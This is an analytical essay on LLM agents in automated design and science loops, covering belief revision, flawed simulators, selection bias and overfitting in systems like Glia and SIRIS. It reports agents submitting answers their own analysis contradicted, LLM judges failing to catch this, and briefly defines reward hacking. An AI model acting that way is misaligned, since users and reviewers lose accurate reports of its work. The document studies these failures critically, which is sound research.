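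It is debatable whether the agents were wrong to favor what they already believed over the new evidence. The odds that a claim is true after new evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by how likely the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how likely it is if the claim is false. Suppose an agent is 99 percent sure of a textbook fact, which is odds of 99 to 1, and finds data that are ten times as likely if the fact is false. The odds drop to 9.9 to 1, or about 91 percent, so the agent should keep its answer but be less confident in it.

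The Claude models did this to some extent. Their average stated confidence fell from 90 to 77 after a reversal and to 69 when the evidence was missing. Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might distrust data that contradict well-known biology, but they object that in most runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict. Even when the reversed data looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, the agents followed them only 67 percent of the time.

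### Noticing a problem and keeping the answer

After Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data, Opus reported that it was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". Across all questions, after the evidence was removed, the Claude models warned in 35 percent of runs that the data could not decide the answer. In 84 percent of the runs with a warning, they still gave the original answer.

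The question format partly explains this, because the agents had to choose one of the listed options. When Zhang and Li added an option saying the data were insufficient, the models chose it in 57 percent of runs with missing evidence and never on intact data. The share of credit they received for the original answer fell from 77 to 31 percent. An agent that can detect missing evidence may only need a way to report it. Glia's Researcher could not easily do so on the routing task, because it was prompted not to come back until it had beaten the baseline.

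In other cases, the agent explained the problem away. Zhang and Li altered a dataset so that the activity of RHO, a gene of the eye's rod cells, appeared in the cone cells instead. Sonnet found that RHO was most active in cones, decided that a column must be mislabelled, and answered "rods" from known biology. Its suspicion was reasonable, and also correct, since Zhang and Li had tampered with the column. But an agent that checks for mislabelled data only when it dislikes the result will tend to confirm what it already believes.

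In an example from Ríos-García and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was identifying a molecule from its spectra and could submit any structure, so the answer format didn't force its choice. It proposed an isopropyl ester, simulated its spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. It wrote that the molecule wasn't an isopropyl ester, but then submitted that structure anyway because simulations are approximate. An approximate simulation can misplace a signal slightly, but that doesn't explain the mismatch, because the two outer branches of an isopropyl group always contain six hydrogen atoms.

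A second model that reviews the work may not catch that an agent ignored the evidence. Zhang and Li gave LLM judges the original answer key and a shortened record of each run, including any statements that evidence was missing. On reversed data, a run that followed the evidence outscored one that ignored it only about 12 percent of the time. When Zhang and Li told the judges to give low marks to answers that the agent's own analysis did not support, this rose to between 73 and 83 percent. A model reviewing a design loop would probably need a similar instruction, because a good benchmark score could otherwise influence it as the answer key did.

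### A register of hypotheses and beliefs

If agents lose track of what they believe, one remedy is to make them write it down. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP), which gives an agent a register of hypotheses and a set of commands for changing it:

1. The agent enters a hypothesis, an observation that would test it and a probability that it is true.
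2. It runs a test with its ordinary tools.
3. It attaches the result to the hypothesis, states whether the result supports or contradicts it, and certifies that the method was sound.
4. It enters a new probability with a reason. The register rejects the change if the agent has not certified the result.
5. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. It can also shelve one that it cannot test further.

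The register keeps every entry permanently. The agent can refine or merge hypotheses only after it has attached evidence to them or reached a verdict on them.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tested HEP on three questions about which crystal structure a particular simulation model predicts for a family of compounds, and why. In one run, the agent gave a plausible textbook mechanism a probability of 0.50, lowered it to 0.14 after testing and marked it as refuted. It proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. Another hypothesis started at 0.45, rose to 0.83 and became part of the final rule. The register records this history, so readers don't have to search through hundreds of messages for it.

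For comparison, they gave one of the questions to an agent that makes a plan, carries it out and revises it. It used the same model and computing tools. Over three runs, an average of 83 percent of its steps were tests, and none were belief updates.

The zero is less surprising given how updates were counted. In the HEP runs, a belief update is a command that changes a probability in the register. The planning agent had no register, so only an explicit statement in its text could count as an update. It may have revised its beliefs implicitly many times by choosing different tests, as GPT-4o did when it corrected its file path. Takahara and Mizoguchi claim only that explicit revision did not emerge from planning alone. They do not report whether HEP's final answers were more accurate than the planning agent's.

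### Whether a recorded update is a real one

An entry in the register shows only that the agent recorded a new probability after a result, not that the result caused the change or that the probability affects what the agent does next. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge this weakness. The agent chooses the probabilities itself and also certifies its own evidence.

In Takahara and Mizoguchi's results, every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up as supported, which should make a reader suspicious. The agent may have been good at recognising strong hypotheses, or it may have tested the ones it favoured too gently. They mention both explanations, but the register is not enough to tell them apart. Reversing the results of a few tests before the agent sees them could help distinguish the two.

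The probabilities for merged hypotheses also look too high. New hypotheses started at 0.35 on average and merged ones at 0.81, which is above the threshold for support. If a merged hypothesis claims everything its parents claim, it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. For example, if four independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Merging can also narrow the claims, which could justify a higher probability. But software could at least warn the agent when a merged hypothesis starts with a higher probability than any of its parents.

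Other research suggests that stated beliefs carry some information. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares models' stated probabilities in medical cases with their decisions. The decisions reflected knowledge missing from the stated probabilities, although the gap was fairly small for the strongest models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares what models say about their opponents in simple games with measurements of their internal beliefs. In the early rounds, updates to the internal beliefs followed probability theory much more closely than updates to the stated ones. A register of stated beliefs could therefore be wrong even when the model has, in some sense, learned from the evidence.

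It is safer to let software do part of the comparison between hypotheses and evidence. EpiCompass reruns each hypothesis on the data, although the language model still chooses the final probabilities. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes agents that express their hypotheses as causal models a computer can run, so that experiments can contradict specific predictions.

A design loop could do the same with little extra work, because its results are already numbers. Before each experiment, the agent would record the score it expects if its hypothesis is right. Glia's first head-room router almost eliminated restarts but slowed the system down. A written prediction would have made it much harder for the Researcher to treat that result as a simple tuning problem.

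### When a good design is enough

For many tasks, engineers can reasonably care more about whether a design works than whether the agent's theory is true. Someone building a load balancer, for example, may just need a fast router. Engineers have built many useful things on wrong theories. The benchmark also forces a kind of belief revision on the agent, because a slow router scores badly even if the agent expected it to be fast. If the test traffic closely matches the real traffic and the score includes everything the operator cares about, the operator can install the fastest design and ignore the explanation.

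The reply fails when someone uses the explanation in place of a measurement, as an operator does when predicting how a design will handle traffic it wasn't tested on. The agent does this during the search whenever it rules out a design without running it or decides that little improvement remains. If it can run thousands of quick simulations, a few random trials can expose a wrong theory. But with only 15 tests on a real cluster, the theory determines most of what the agent tries, and it may never test a better design. Whether the agent believes unwelcome results also matters when the simulator is wrong, because the score will then be wrong too.

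None of these studies tested an agent that designs computer systems, and there are reasons to expect different results. A model may remember the right answer to a science question from its training, but it can't remember the best router because no one knows it in advance. On four synthetic genetics problems, where the models had little to remember, Zhang and Li found that inaccurate analysis was the main limit. The agents' answers changed correctly with the data in 53 percent of cases, and two runs on identical data agreed in 47 percent. But models know a great deal about scheduling and caching, so an agent could still choose a familiar remedy even when measurements from an unusual system contradict it.

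Ríos-García and colleagues set tasks that allowed only 20 to 40 model calls, and two of their three models were weak even by the standards of early 2026. Glia's Researcher had more calls and better instructions. It abandoned its theory of uneven memory use when its routers failed, but only after the Supervisor asked why they had failed.

The same test would be cheap to run on a design loop. It would have to change the simulator itself, not just the log, because the Researcher can rerun the simulator and add its own measurements. In one version, an evicted request could resume exactly where it stopped, with no overhead, so that restarts waste no work. In another, the GPUs could have ample memory but process prompts slowly. A Researcher that learns from its experiments should stop blaming restarts in the first version and memory in the second. The comparison would also need a version with an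 irrelevant change and the original simulator. Three runs of each of the four would make 12 runs, at about $5 each, or $60 in model fees.

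## When the simulator is wrong

An agent that revises its conclusions whenever new measurements contradict them can still go wrong, because the measurements may be wrong. Every simulator leaves things out, which is partly why it runs faster than the real system. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists what some well-known simulators simplify. Vidur, which Glia's agent used, adds up the cached text that all the requests in a batch must read but ignores how that text is divided among them. It can therefore treat one long request and three short ones the same as four of medium length.

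Such errors may not matter in a design loop, because the simulator only has to rank the designs correctly, which is easier than predicting how fast each one will be.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A predicted time is the true time plus an error. For two designs, A and B:

predicted A − predicted B = (true A − true B) + (error A − error B)

If the simulator leaves out the same two seconds from both designs, the errors cancel when the designs are compared. The simulator ranks them in the wrong order only if its errors favour the slower design by more than the true gap between the two.

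Hwang and colleagues give a case in which the same flaw is harmless on one workload and harmful on another. Some clusters process a prompt on one GPU and write the answer on another, so the KV cache has to travel over the network. One design, "stay", writes the answer where it processed the prompt and moves nothing. Another, "move", sends the cache to whichever other GPU has the least work. All the transfers leaving a GPU should share one network connection, but the flawed simulator gives each pair of GPUs its own, so simultaneous transfers to different GPUs never slow each other down. The table shows p95 latency in seconds:

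| Design | Workload 1, flawed | Workload 1, correct | Workload 2, flawed | Workload 2, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 3.47 | 3.47 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Move | 2.83 | 3.03 | 1.65 | 2.06 |
| Faster design | Move | Move | Move | Stay |

On the first workload, the flawed simulator omits 0.20 seconds of delay from "move", which appears to lead by 0.64 seconds and would still win with the delay included. On the second workload, the transfers are about twice as large. The simulator omits 0.41 seconds, more than the apparent lead of 0.17 seconds, so it ranks the slower design first.

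A simulator's average accuracy does not reliably indicate whether it ranks designs correctly. For the second workload, the flawed simulator predicted three of the four designs exactly and the fourth 20 percent too low, but it ranked the wrong design first. In one of the study's routing problems, another flawed simulator overestimated all four designs by between 26 and 49 percent but ranked them correctly.

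Simulator error is most likely to reverse the ranking of two designs when their results are close. Glia's router beat the baseline by about 17 seconds in simulation, so Vidur's errors on the two would have to differ by more than that to reverse their order. But an error of one second could have changed the choice of 0.6 as the ratio of answer length to prompt length, because the best and worst ratios tested were only a second apart. A search tends to find large gains first and then choose among similar designs, so its last improvements are usually the least certain.

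### Seven altered simulators

Hwang and colleagues, who work at KAIST and Microsoft Research Asia, tested whether language models can tell a harmless flaw from a harmful one. They took a simulator of LLM serving, treated its predictions as correct, and made seven altered versions with one changed computation each:

| Design problem | Altered computation | Pairs of workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Which replica gets a request | Counts reused prompt text only up to 512 tokens | 6 |
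| | Counts reused prompt text only in units of 256 tokens | 6 |
| Where to write the answer | Gives each pair of GPUs its own network link | 6 |
| How much of a prompt to process per step | Skips part of the interpolation between measured costs | 5 |
| | Takes the cost of the largest request instead of the sum | 2 |
| | Swaps the two coordinates when looking up a cost | 2 |
| | Interpolates with a wrong formula | 2 |

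(Reused text matters in routing because many prompts begin with the same passage, and a replica that has already processed it can skip that work.)

The two workloads in each pair have the same four candidate designs, and the altered simulator recommends the same design on both. On one workload, the original simulator also recommends that design, so the altered simulator's recommendation is "upheld". On the other, the original recommends a different design, so the altered simulator's recommendation is "overturned". A model that spots the flaw and always reacts the same way can solve at most one of the two.

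In each conversation, a model received one problem along with the system's specification, the code of the designs, the workload, and the altered simulator's code, predictions and logs. It could read and search these files but not run anything, and nobody told it that the simulator had been altered. After it chose a design, a second message asked it to review the choice and name any limitation of the simulator it considered important.

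The scoring uses two percentages: U, the share of correct choices on upheld problems, and O, the share on overturned ones. Judgement, J, is their average, and disposition, D, is half their difference:

J = (U + O) ÷ 2 and D = (U − O) ÷ 2.

A model that always follows the simulator gets every upheld problem right (U = 100) and every overturned one wrong (O = 0), so J = 50 and D = +50. A model that always rejects the recommendation cannot get a J above 50 either, even if it finds the right alternative every time.

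Thirteen models tried each problem three times, which makes 87 attempts at a pair for each model. The table gives their results after the review, with J before the review for comparison:

| Model | U | O | J before review | J | D | Pairs solved, of 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92 | 99 | 88 | 95 | −3 | 79 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79 | 93 | 79 | 86 | −7 | 65 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77 | 56 | 59 | 67 | +10 | 37 |
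| GPT-6 Sol | 94 | 37 | 55 | 66 | +29 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 39 | 51 | 63 | +24 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82 | 45 | 54 | 63 | +18 | 30 |
| Grok 4.6 | 95 | 30 | 59 | 63 | +33 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97 | 23 | 57 | 60 | +37 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99 | 18 | 50 | 59 | +40 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83 | 22 | 51 | 52 | +30 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97 | 6 | 49 | 51 | +45 | 5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 100 | 2 | 50 | 51 | +49 | 2 |
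| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99 | 0 | 50 | 49 | +49 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored far higher than the other models, none of which solved even half of its pairs. The weakest three scored about the same as a rule that always follows the simulator. A flawed simulator was still better than none, since J fell to between 20 and 37 without any simulator files. With the unaltered simulator, twelve of the thirteen models scored at least 97.

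Glia used o3 and GPT-5, which are older than every GPT model in this test. If Glia's models had similar difficulties, its good results depended on Vidur ranking the designs correctly, because the Researcher probably would not have noticed a wrong ranking.

### Finding the flaw and estimating its effect

Models often found the flaw and still chose the wrong design. The published counts add up to 2,262 answers, of which 1,238 identified the altered computation. About a quarter of those 1,238 answers (319) were wrong. In 190 cases the model kept a recommendation that the flaw had made invalid. In another 102 it abandoned a valid one, and in the remaining 27 it rejected an invalid recommendation but chose another wrong design. For the eight models with published losses, abandoning a valid recommendation typically raised p95 latency by 14 percent, and keeping an invalid one typically raised it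 by 24 percent.

Judging by several of the published conversations, the models went wrong by not estimating how much the simulator's flaw mattered. On the first workload in the network example, GPT-6.1 Sol noticed that the transfers should share a connection, recalculated the latency of "move" as about 3.03 seconds and correctly kept "move". Gemini 3.8 Flash found the same flaw, wrote that it caused "severe contention" and wrongly switched without estimating anything. On the second workload, Gemini found the flaw again, estimated the corrected latency at 2.02 seconds, close to the true 2.06, and correctly switched to "stay".

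In a smaller experiment, a more specific prompt raised the number of pairs solved from 61 to 74 out of 120. Hwang and colleagues asked models to compare the flaw's effect on each design, and not to keep or drop the recommendation merely because a flaw existed.

Simply telling a model to check the simulator's code had a less consistent effect. With that instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the flaw in 166 of 174 answers, up from 112 without it. It solved 25 more overturned problems but 16 fewer upheld ones, so much of the change came from trusting the simulator less. GPT-5.6 Luna also found more flaws, but its judgement got slightly worse.

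Seeing a simulator's output may make its flaws harder to judge. When GPT-5.6 Sol had the simulator's code and cost data but no results, it chose the option the flawed simulator ranked first on 31 of the 87 overturned problems. It did so on 59 when it was also given the predictions, and on 69 when it was given the logs instead of the predictions. GPT-6.1 Sol rarely made this mistake in any version. Only these two models were tested, but the result is a reason to have an agent examine the simulator before it sees any scores, which in a design loop means before the first experiment.

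### The effect of a second look

The review raised J for twelve of the thirteen models, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, a gain of 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, for almost no net gain. GPT-6 Astra already had nearly all the overturned problems right, and it improved by restoring 14 valid recommendations it had rejected too hastily.

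The review gave the models no new evidence, but they could open files they had skipped the first time. GPT-5.6 Sol read the altered code in 4 percent of first turns but in 80 percent of conversations overall. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reading files that were available from the start. Hwang and colleagues did not compare the review with an independent second attempt, so it is unclear whether reconsidering an answer works better than starting again.

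A suspicious reviewer can also reject a good simulator. Grok 4.7 scored only 90 with the unaltered simulator, and in all 18 of those errors it challenged correct cost measurements and abandoned the right design.

### How far the SIRIS results reach

The set contains equal numbers of upheld and overturned problems, which is a fair way to test judgement but may not match practice. Suppose a flawed simulator recommends the wrong design only 10 percent of the time. Always following it would be right in 90 percent of cases. At their measured rates, GPT-6.1 Sol would be right in about 80 percent and GPT-6 Astra in about 93 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 would do better than the simulator by less than one point, because they nearly always follow it. A team whose simulator is usually right about the best design could therefore choose the wrong one more often if it let most of these models overrule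 the simulator.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The study covers one kind of system and one family of simulators. The simulators' flaws are artificial, and a reader can find them by comparing the code with the specification. A real simulator's specification may itself be wrong or incomplete. The "correct" answers also come from a simulator, and no model in the study improved a real system's performance by overruling a recommendation.

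The models also could not repair the suspicious line and rerun the simulation, which an engineer would probably try first. Glia's Researcher can do that. Rerunning the repaired simulation would avoid much of the difficulty of estimating a flaw's effect, but only after the agent had found the flaw.

### What Glia tested on real GPUs

Hamadanian and colleagues built Glia's router into Production Stack, an open-source router for vLLM, and ran it on four real A10 GPUs with the model they had simulated. They measured slowdown, a request's response time divided by the time it would take on an idle system. At 7.5 requests per second, LLQ's slowdown was more than 4.5 times that of Glia's router.

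In simulation, Glia's best router cut mean response time by a factor of 2.2, so it may seem to work even better in reality. The difference could come from the measure. Suppose two requests would take 2 and 40 seconds on an idle system, and each waits 20 seconds in a queue. If a new router cuts both waits to 3 seconds, the averages change as follows:

| | Wait of 20 s | Wait of 3 s | Improvement |
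|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response time | 41 s | 24 s | 1.7 times |
| Mean slowdown | 6.25 | 1.8 | 3.5 times |

The second average improves more because the same wait slows a short request by a much larger factor than a long one. If the team averaged each request's slowdown this way, the real and simulated results may be quite close.

The hardware test compared Glia's router only with LLQ and a rule that sends requests to each GPU in turn. It is good evidence that Vidur ranked these three correctly despite its simplifications. The claim that Glia designs better routers than FunSearch, OpenEvolve or the human expert still depends on simulation, and Vidur's errors might not cancel out in those comparisons. FunSearch's printed program lets forecast memory use reach 103 percent, whereas Glia's keeps a reserve, so if Vidur modeled the effect of evictions inaccurately, the size of the error would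 probably differ between the two designs. Running the best program from each method on the same four GPUs would resolve most of this uncertainty.

Glia's largest cost claim was also tested only in simulation. The team simulated a workload that rose and fell between 7.5 and 22.5 requests per second and asked Glia for an autoscaler, a rule that switches GPUs on and off. The autoscaler had to minimize GPU time while keeping the p95 slowdown below 5. The new autoscaler reduced GPU-hours by 13 percent, and adding Glia's router and batch scheduler brought the saving to 40 percent.

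That figure combines three designs, and only the router has a published test on real hardware. Autoscaling is also sensitive to details that a simulator can easily get wrong. For example, a real GPU takes time to start and load a model. A simulator that underestimated this delay would favour a rule that keeps few spare GPUs over one that keeps more.

### The video-streaming precedent

Pensieve, the earlier system for choosing the picture quality of streamed video, learned its rule in simulation. The rule chooses a quality for every few seconds of video. If it chooses too high, the connection may not keep up and the picture stalls. Pensieve's developers reported that it beat the alternatives, including in tests on real networks.

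*Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) tested Pensieve on the public through a free television website called Puffer. The site randomly assigned each visit one of five rules for choosing video quality, without telling viewers which one. The main experiment covered about 459,000 streams and eight and a half years of viewing time. A simple older rule, based mainly on how many seconds of video the player has in reserve, delivered better picture quality than Pensieve and stalled about as often (0.19 percent of the time against 0.17, within the margin of error).

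To see why, Yan and colleagues built an emulator like the one in Pensieve's original evaluation, which replayed recorded network speeds to real browsers. In the emulator, Pensieve stalled less than any other rule. They also trained two versions of their own system, Fugu, one on data from the emulator and one on data from real viewers. The version trained on real data gave the best picture quality of the five rules and stalled less than all but one. The version trained in the emulator did worse on the real site than every other rule. The two versions differed only in their training data, so training in the emulator almost certainly caused the poor result.

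The comparison put Pensieve at some disadvantage because it was optimized for a high data rate, while Puffer scored picture quality, and the team could not adapt it to the new measure. On slow connections, Pensieve stalled less often than the simple rule but had a worse picture.

Glia's router has an advantage over Pensieve because an engineer can read its code and look for rules that depend on a quirk of the simulator. But a readable rule can still contain numbers that the agent tuned to one simulated workload, as Glia's does.

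Real tests can be imprecise too. Only about 3 percent of Puffer's streams stalled at all, so chance strongly affected the averages. Even after 1.75 years of viewing per rule, each rule's stalling rate was uncertain by 10 to 17 percent in either direction. Yan and colleagues point out that earlier studies had claimed improvements of about that size from real-world tests lasting hours or days. A short trial on real hardware can show that a design isn't disastrous, but it may not show which of two good designs is better.

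### Loops that change their own simulator

If the simulator is wrong, an LLM could also improve it. *AI-Driven Research for Databases* (Cheng, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that does this for PostgreSQL, a widely used database. PostgreSQL keeps some pages of data in memory and uses a rule to choose which page to remove when it needs space. To test one new rule on the real database, the team has to recompile the program, load the data and run the queries. This takes over an hour, so hundreds of tests would take weeks.

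An LLM wrote the first simulator with only PostgreSQL's standard rule as a guide, and the result closely copied the database's own page store. It left out how far each running query had read through a table, because another part of the database holds that information. The search therefore could not discover rules that use it to predict which pages a query will need next. Looser versions of the simulator allowed rules that would be impractical in PostgreSQL, such as searching the whole memory for every decision.

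The team then put the simulator inside a second loop:

1. An LLM proposes changes to the simulator, using the real database's code and several existing rules as a guide.
2. OpenEvolve searches for good rules in the changed simulator, for 50 rounds.
3. The software builds the best rules into PostgreSQL, checks that they work and measures them there.
4. These measurements decide which version of the simulator to keep and what to change next.

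At first, the simulator scored a rule by how often the required page was already in memory. Removing a page with unsaved changes means writing it to disk, which takes about 200 microseconds, while reading a page in sequence takes about 20, so two rules with the same score could take very different amounts of time. After five rounds of this outer loop, the simulator included these times, and the search found a rule that favors removing pages without unsaved changes. On the real PostgreSQL, the required page was in memory up to 19.8 percent more often with this rule than with the best existing one, and the volume of data moved fell by 11.4 percent.

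A second task in the same study contains a ranking error that nobody planted. An index helps a database find data faster, and an index advisor is a program that chooses which indexes to build. Researchers often compare advisors by the database's estimate of how much work each choice will save. On one standard benchmark, an advisor called DB2Advis cut the estimated work by 49.7 percent and its rival Extend by 42.6 percent, but queries ran 7.8 percent slower with DB2Advis's choice. The estimate counts every page as a disk read, although many pages are already in memory. A search that optimised the estimate would have moved towards the worse design.

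In both tasks, the loop could detect its errors because it checked its simulators against measurements from a real database that it had not designed. If it had judged each new simulator by scores obtained inside that simulator, it could have appeared to improve by making the simulation easier. Hwang and colleagues similarly argue that evaluating agents that modify their simulators requires a reference that does not change with the simulator.

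Glia's Researcher can edit its simulator too, but in the routing task it received no results from real GPUs during the search. The later hardware test was enough to confirm the final router, but it could not recover any good design that Vidur had wrongly scored as slow.

Even measurements on a real system can be a weak check if the search loop uses them too often. In the memory task, Cheng and colleagues searched on some of a benchmark's queries, then reported results on the full set, including the queries used in the search. The check was stronger in the index task, where the team searched on one benchmark and also tested on another. On the second benchmark, the new advisor's indexes made queries 5.8 percent faster than the best existing advisor's did.

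### Into production

A design can pass a test on four GPUs and still fail under live traffic, so companies often try a new version on a small share of their machines first and roll it out more widely only if nothing goes wrong.

Published evidence from this last step is scarce. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares five projects that score designs in simulators or similar test set-ups, including Glia and the Berkeley group's work. Of these, only AlphaEvolve has a reported production deployment. It used a simulator built from snapshots of past workloads to evolve a rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres.

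In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. Such long use across so many machines is much stronger evidence that the rule is safe to run than a simulation is. The size of the gain is less certain, because the figure is the company's own, and Google does not explain in the passage on the scheduler how it measured the gain or whether it introduced the rule in stages. A difference of 0.7 percent is valuable at Google's scale but would be very hard to detect in a small trial.

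Puffer could assign each visit at random because one viewer's video hardly affects another's. In a staged test of Glia's router, however, requests on the same GPUs would compete for memory, so two routers sharing a cluster would affect each other's results. The operator would have to divide the GPUs into separate groups, send each group a random share of the traffic and run one router on each. The operator should also record how long the longest prompts wait, because the average could improve even if those prompts were delayed.

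## When the score improves and the design does not

Even with an accurate simulator, the design with the best score may be no better than the one it replaces. Its score may be due to chance variation in the measurement, or it may work well only on the test workload. It may also have raised the score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. These problems need different remedies, because repeating the measurement will usually expose a lucky result but not a program that skips half its work.

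### How much luck the best design has

Suppose a loop tests 100 routers that are all equally good, with a true mean response time of 40 seconds. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 second, so most results fall between 38 and 42 seconds. The loop keeps the lowest, which will be about 37.5 seconds on average. It seems to have gained 2.5 seconds, but it has only picked the measurement with the luckiest error. This effect, selection bias, grows with the number of designs:

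| Equally good designs tested | How much faster the best one looks than it is |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s |
| 4 | 1.0 s |
| 20 | 1.9 s |
| 100 | 2.5 s |
| 1,000 | 3.2 s |

These are averages, calculated for independent errors that follow a bell curve. If the errors are three times as large, so is the bias.

In a real search the designs differ, so the winner owes its score partly to quality and partly to luck. On average, the real share of its lead over a typical design is:

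variance of true times ÷ (variance of true times + variance of errors).

Early in a search, the true times might have a standard deviation of 3 seconds. With errors of 1 second, the best of 100 designs looks 7.9 seconds faster than average, and nine tenths of that lead is real. Later, when the loop is adjusting a good design, the standard deviation of the true times might be 0.5 seconds. With the same errors, the best of 100 looks 2.8 seconds faster than average, but only about 0.6 seconds of that is real.

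Noise can also make a loop throw away good designs. If a new program is half a second faster than its parent, a single measurement of each will put them in the wrong order more than a third of the time.

Selection bias can also enter after the search, when researchers choose which run to report. Cheng and colleagues list a 7 percent improvement on a task to improve how a team of AI agents works together. But averaged over three runs, every combination of loop and model scored below the human design's 0.380. The best combination averaged 0.333, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The best of three such runs would typically score about 0.46, so the 7 percent may come from one good run.

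### Measuring the winner again

Some evaluations are so noisy that a few repeats barely help. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a design loop that rewrites the code of reinforcement-learning algorithms. One of the loop's programs had to train a simulated robot arm to pick up an object and move it. The program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

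The new program averages 965 points over three runs, against 6.8 for the original algorithm, and Li and colleagues report this as a 141-fold improvement. Its median is 3.9, which is lower than the original's average. The one success is probably meaningful, since the original algorithm never scored close to it. But three runs are too few to tell whether the new program works one time in three or one time in twenty.

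RLDiscover tests its candidates in stages to save compute. It trains every candidate for 50,000 steps with one seed, promising ones for 200,000 steps with two seeds, and the best five for a million steps with three. For 230 candidates this takes about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 for testing them all fully. But an algorithm that starts slowly and ends well may never get past the first stage.

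The last stage still leaves some selection bias. RLDiscover chooses the best of the five finalists by their scores on three seeds, and the published results appear to be the same scores. The original algorithm was also run on three seeds, but it was not chosen from five candidates. Li and colleagues report improvements on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. Some are far too large for the bias to matter, but others are tiny. On one walking task the score rose from 3,733 to 3,786, while the new program's runs had a standard deviation of 822. If five equally good finalists had varied that much, the best would have looked more than 500 points better than it was.

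A team can remove this bias cheaply, because only the finalists need the extra tests:

1. Measure each design once during the search.
2. Run the best few again on new seeds and choose one of them.
3. Run the chosen design and the baseline on a third set of seeds, and report only these results.

The last step should use the same seeds for both designs. A difficult burst of traffic then slows them both, and much of its effect cancels out in the comparison. Averaging also helps, but slowly. Halving the error of a single run takes four runs, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100. Cheng and colleagues recommend the median of several measurements for noisy tasks, which keeps one extreme result from deciding the outcome. They also had to isolate their timing tests of one program, because other work on the same machine changed the result.

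Rerunning the benchmark in Glia's routing task would probably not reveal whether a design's score depended on luck, because every run replays the same file of about 7,500 requests and should give roughly the same score. Any luck comes from the file itself, such as where the bursts fall and which requests have very long answers. Measuring its effect would require testing designs on new files generated with the same settings. Hamadanian and colleagues repeated each search with ten random seeds, which shows how much the searches vary, but they do not describe scoring the finished routers on newly generated traffic in the simulator.

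### When a design fits only one workload

A design can also exploit real patterns in the test traffic that other traffic lacks. Its gain will then recur with new seeds, as long as they produce the same kind of traffic. Testing the design on a held-out workload, which the search never uses, can reveal this overfitting.

The held-out workload should differ from the search workload in the ways that real traffic is likely to. If a team records one day of requests and sets aside a random fifth, both parts contain the same customers and the same busy hour. Requests from another week would be a harder and more useful test. Variety during the search also matters. Cheng and colleagues studied the task of finishing jobs on cheap cloud machines before a deadline, and found that a search using one pattern of machine availability produced policies that did worse on unseen workloads. Using a wider range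 of patterns reduced the problem.

Including the workloads used in the search in the final result hides some of the overfitting. For the same task, Cheng and colleagues let the search use 30 percent of the recorded patterns and reported results on the full set, which apparently includes that 30 percent. If a policy saves 10 percent on the patterns it was designed for and 4 percent on the others, the average saving on the full set is 5.8 percent, but an operator should expect 4 percent on new patterns. Cheng and colleagues report an average saving of 6 percent over the best published policy, and up to 35 percent on individual patterns. The 35 percent is the best of many results, so it is a poor estimate of the saving on a new pattern.

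A held-out workload becomes less reliable as a test the more it is used to choose between designs. Suppose a team runs 20 searches, tests each winner on the same held-out workload and publishes the best result. If the winners are equally good and the error is 1 second, the published time will be 1.9 seconds too low on average, just as if the team had selected on the search workload. This can happen without anyone cheating. The bias is worse if the agent sees its held-out score, because it can then design for that workload directly.

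The usual solution is to keep one held-out workload for choosing between designs and another for a single final test. Operators of live systems can also test a design on next week's traffic, which no search can have used.

### Glia's second setting

The clearest published example of a router that fits one workload is the human expert's, which missed the 1.5-second limit on the time to the first token in Glia's task with long prompts. The goal was to process as many requests per second as possible within that limit, using eight H100 GPUs to serve a model with 70 billion parameters. Prompts were about 70 times as long as answers, and a new request arrived whenever one finished, which kept 200 requests in progress.

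The expert's router met that limit only up to 1.5 requests per second. In the main test, its delays were longer than those of the simple standard rules, including the one that sends requests to each GPU in turn. A new router that Glia designed for this setting met the limit up to 7 requests per second.

The comparison is uneven, because it tests one router on the workload it was designed for and the other on a workload its designer had never seen. Hamadanian and colleagues do not report a test of Glia's first router in the new setting. The result is good evidence that a specialised design can fail elsewhere and that Glia can produce a new one, but it does not show that Glia's designs transfer to new settings better than a person's.

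Glia's first router may well struggle here too. It assumes 60 answer tokens for every 100 prompt tokens, but the figure here is between one and two. For a prompt of 7,000 tokens with an answer of 100, it would set aside 700 blocks of memory when the request needs 444. It could therefore hold requests back while a GPU still had room, and that wait counts towards the time to the first token. It also takes short prompts first, which lowers the average wait but could push long prompts past the 1.5-second limit.

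An engineer could correct the ratio in a minute, so it would be useful to test the router both as published and with the ratio adjusted. If the adjusted version did well, the design would work in the new setting and only the ratio would have been specific to the old workload. The published comparison can't separate the effect of the design from that of the ratio, even for the expert's router, because the workload, hardware, language model and goal all changed at once.

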